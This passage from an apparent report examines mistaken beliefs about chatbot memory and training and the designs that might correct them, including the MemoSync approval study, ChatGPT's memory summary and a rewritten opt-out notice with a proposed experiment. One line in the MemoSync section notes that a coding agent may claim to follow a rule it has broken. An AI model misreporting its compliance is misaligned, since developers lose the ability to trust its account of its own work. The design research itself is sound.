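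These checks cover the wording of the suggestions and the quality of the answers. The paper reports no trial with users, so it doesn't establish whether people would accept the suggestions or whether ChatGPT would save less about them. Some questions also need personal details, such as the symptoms of a person asking whether they might have diabetes. Even a reworded question goes into the chat logs.

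### Approval before saving

*MemoSync* (Baiqiao Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more demanding design on people who use AI coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's instructions. These agents keep notes between sessions, and developers often can't tell which notes an agent is using.

Before the agent starts work, MemoSync lists the notes it proposes to save. The developer approves, edits or rejects each one, and decides whether it applies to the session, the project or all future work. MemoSync then lists the notes that will go into the context for the current task, and the developer can add or remove notes. While the agent works, it cites the notes it is using in its messages. Afterwards, a separate run of the model checks whether the agent followed each note, because an agent may report following a rule it has broken.

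The researchers compared MemoSync with an automatic memory, similar to those in ChatGPT and Claude, and with a text file that the developer and the agent could both edit. Each design had 44 users, who built parts of two rental websites in four sessions.

| Average result | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Shared text file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what the agent had stored | 93.6% | 87.1% | 76.2% |
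| Match between stored notes and what the developer wanted | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
| Score on the programming tasks | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Number of times developers checked the memory | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |

MemoSync's users checked the memory far more often but did not report a heavier workload. They were not significantly better than users of the automatic memory at saying whether a note applied to one session, one project or everything. The lack of a clear improvement is disappointing for anyone who hopes to adapt the design for ordinary chatbots, whose users often need to know whether a detail from one conversation can appear in another.

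The knowledge score also has a flaw. Participants saw a list of everything the agent had stored and rated how completely it remembered each item. Every item was fully stored, so the top rating was always correct. Someone who trusted the list without thinking would have got a perfect score, and nobody lost points for believing the agent had stored something it hadn't.

A better measure compared people's estimates of how much each note had affected the agent's work with the actual effect, as judged by another AI model. The average error was 0.19 points on a five-point scale with MemoSync and about 0.4 with each of the other designs, so people seemed to understand better how the agent used its notes when they had MemoSync. It is less clear that this understanding caused the higher task scores, because MemoSync also chose notes differently and was already ahead in the first session.

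### What users see in ChatGPT

In June 2026, ChatGPT gained a memory summary that lets users inspect what it has already remembered. According to Thurrott, the summary is under "Personalization" in the settings. Users can type a correction or highlight a passage and correct it there. They can also delete the remembered information and turn memory off.

OpenAI's launch announcement describes tests of whether ChatGPT recalled facts about a user, followed their preferences and kept its information up to date. These tests don't measure whether people who have read the summary can predict what ChatGPT might bring up next. Researchers could test that by showing people their own summaries, asking them which of 20 personal facts ChatGPT could mention, and then questioning ChatGPT to check their predictions. In the 2026 audit of five chatbots, ChatGPT revealed many facts that were missing from the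 memory page, which gives some reason to expect mistakes.

Companies also put short statements about AI on the screen. In the Ad Council's *GenAI Study*, a survey of more than 1,500 people in the United States, the most popular descriptions mentioned user feedback and product improvement, and admitted limitations without overemphasising them. This is evidence of what people like, but a popular statement can still mislead. Feedback does help to improve chatbots, but a user who already believes that every chat retrains the model may take such a statement as confirmation.

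### Beliefs and possible remedies

The table matches common mistaken beliefs with designs that could correct them. Several of the designs have only indirect evidence behind them.

| Mistaken belief | Design that addresses it | Evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a chatbot retrains it at once | A short lesson on context and training | A lesson on a music recommender improved understanding for five days; a role-play lesson raised self-reported AI literacy | Whether users stop expecting corrections to last |
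| It forgets everything when the chat ends | Memory summary and "Sources" display | OpenAI's tests measured the model's recall | Whether readers can predict what ChatGPT will bring up |
| It saves only what people ask it to save | Approval before saving | Developers had a more accurate idea of how an agent used its notes | Whether people would keep checking notes in everyday chats |
| A passing remark won't become a memory | Warning and rewording before sending | Checks of about 36 messages, with no users | Whether people accept the rewording and ChatGPT then saves less |
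| The memory page lists everything | A statement on the page of what it leaves out | An audit found that facts were missing from the page | Whether the statement changes what people type |
| Without stored notes, it treats everyone alike | Dashboard of the model's assumptions | Reactions of 19 users | Whether people can tell a temporary assumption from a stored profile |
| Opting out removes what the model has learned | A notice that separates future chats, logs and learned patterns | 36 per cent of Malki's participants expected removal | Whether the notice corrects the belief |
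| The model will repeat a secret to a stranger tomorrow | A list of the real ways one user can affect another | None from these designs | Whether it reduces the fear without hiding real risks |
| A worse reply means other users have taught it badly | A dated record of changes to the model, system prompt and settings | None from these designs | Whether people make better guesses about the cause |

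### A clearer opt-out notice

OpenAI's help page on memory has one sentence on how to opt out of "Improve the model for everyone", the training setting: "You can turn that setting off in Data controls." A reader could come away thinking that the switch also deletes old chats or makes the model forget them. A fuller notice could appear when someone turns the setting off:

> "Improve the model for everyone" is now off. We won't use new chats to train our models, but if you rate a reply, we may still train on that whole conversation. Turning this off does not delete the chats we already have. We keep them until you delete them, and removal can then take up to 30 days, with some exceptions. We [may / will not] use them in future training. If we have already trained a model on your chats, turning this off does not remove what the model learned from them. Memory has a separate setting.

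OpenAI would have to choose between the words in brackets, because its promise covers new conversations and doesn't mention older ones. The vague version leaves this open. OpenAI would also need to add a line for people in its cybersecurity access programme, whose sessions it may use for training anyway. Anthropic could write that stored chats will also stay out of future training, while Google would have to warn Gemini users that turning off "Keep Activity" stops the app from saving future chats to their history.

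Researchers could test the notice by randomly showing chatbot users either the original wording or the new one in a working copy of the settings screen. Participants would complete a task there, so they could skip the notice as they might at home. The researchers would then describe a man who typed his brother's diagnosis into a chatbot in March and opted out of training in June. They would ask whether the company could train on a chat from July, whether it still had the March chat, and whether a model trained in May would lose what it had learned. Each question should have a "don't know" option.

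In Malki's survey, 36 per cent expected the switch to remove learned patterns, which can serve as a rough baseline. If the new notice reduced that share to 20 per cent, a study with about 125 people per version would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a reduction to 26 per cent with the same probability would require about 335 people per version.

The same study could measure behaviour by asking participants to get rid of an old chat and recording whether they deleted it or only changed the training setting. It should ask separately whether they would confide in the chatbot and whether they believed the company's promise. The new notice might overcorrect, so the study should also check whether it increases the share of people who wrongly expect the company to keep training on their data after they opt out. That share was 10 per cent in Malki's survey. Asking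 the same questions a month later would show whether people remembered what they had read.

### Unread notices and false assurance

Many people will ignore a notice however clearly a company words it, and its position may matter more than its wording. *Behind the Feed* (2026) proposes classifying the cues that social media apps give about their algorithms by where they appear, how much effort they take to reach, how specific they are and what the user can do about them. A help page takes a lot of effort to reach, while an approval box appears when the user is making a decision.

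Approval boxes can become tiresome, though. Nine developers used MemoSync on their own projects for a week, and some wanted it to stop asking them to confirm simple instructions. Chatbot users might start approving everything without reading it. Kizilcec's results suggest a compromise, since the amount of explanation seemed to matter mainly to students whose grade had surprised them. A chatbot could keep its explanations short and offer more when a reply draws on an old memory, because the user is then likely to wonder where the information came from.

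Notices can also help people who never read them if the promises are specific enough for journalists, regulators and researchers to compare with what the product does. But no wording directly protects a user who doesn't read it, so the default setting still matters.

People who do look may be reassured by a control that does less than they think. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" leaves the source in place. According to Thurrott's report on the launch, turning off the new memory system brought back the older saved memories, so a user who expected no memory would have been wrong. Even with memory turned off altogether, OpenAI may use context for safety and security in rare, high-risk situations.

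Facebook's explanations of its advertising had a similar weakness. In 2017 the company introduced a "why am I seeing this?" button and a page listing what it had inferred about each user. Privacy International's *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* describes how researchers checked the explanations by running their own advertisements. They found that the ad explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading.

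This is a serious objection, because a falsely reassured person may disclose more than someone given no control. Companies can reduce the danger by stating each control's limits beside it and letting outsiders test it. Researchers who evaluate a control should ask people both what they believe and how sure they are. Kulesza's less informed group grew more confident without learning any more, which would have looked like progress if only confidence had been measured.

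### Outdated details and vague promises

An accurate explanation may become outdated. Someone who learned in early 2024 that ChatGPT starts every conversation afresh had a false belief a year later. Lessons should therefore focus on distinctions that change slowly, such as the one between product memory and training. Retention periods and setting names belong in a dated notice that the company updates whenever the product changes. Lin's questions about storage and reuse will also remain useful after the answers change.

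Companies may have reasons to avoid such precision. Fewer people may turn off a training setting they don't understand, and a broad statement gives the company more freedom to change what it does. These incentives don't show that any company has been vague on purpose. Help pages also use qualifiers such as "may" and "depending on" because they cover several plans and countries.

Clear promises can also have commercial benefits. A customer like Samsung, which worried about code stored on outside servers, has reason to prefer a supplier with precise rules on storage and deletion. But in Kizilcec's experiment, disappointed students trusted the system less when they saw more of the evidence. A company that chooses its notices by measuring trust or satisfaction may therefore pick the one that tells people less.

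Regulators could require companies to test whether users understand their notices, and to publish the questions and results. Outside researchers could run much of the test with only the text of the notice, a copy of the settings screen and enough participants. They would need access to the company's records, however, to check whether it does what its notice promises.
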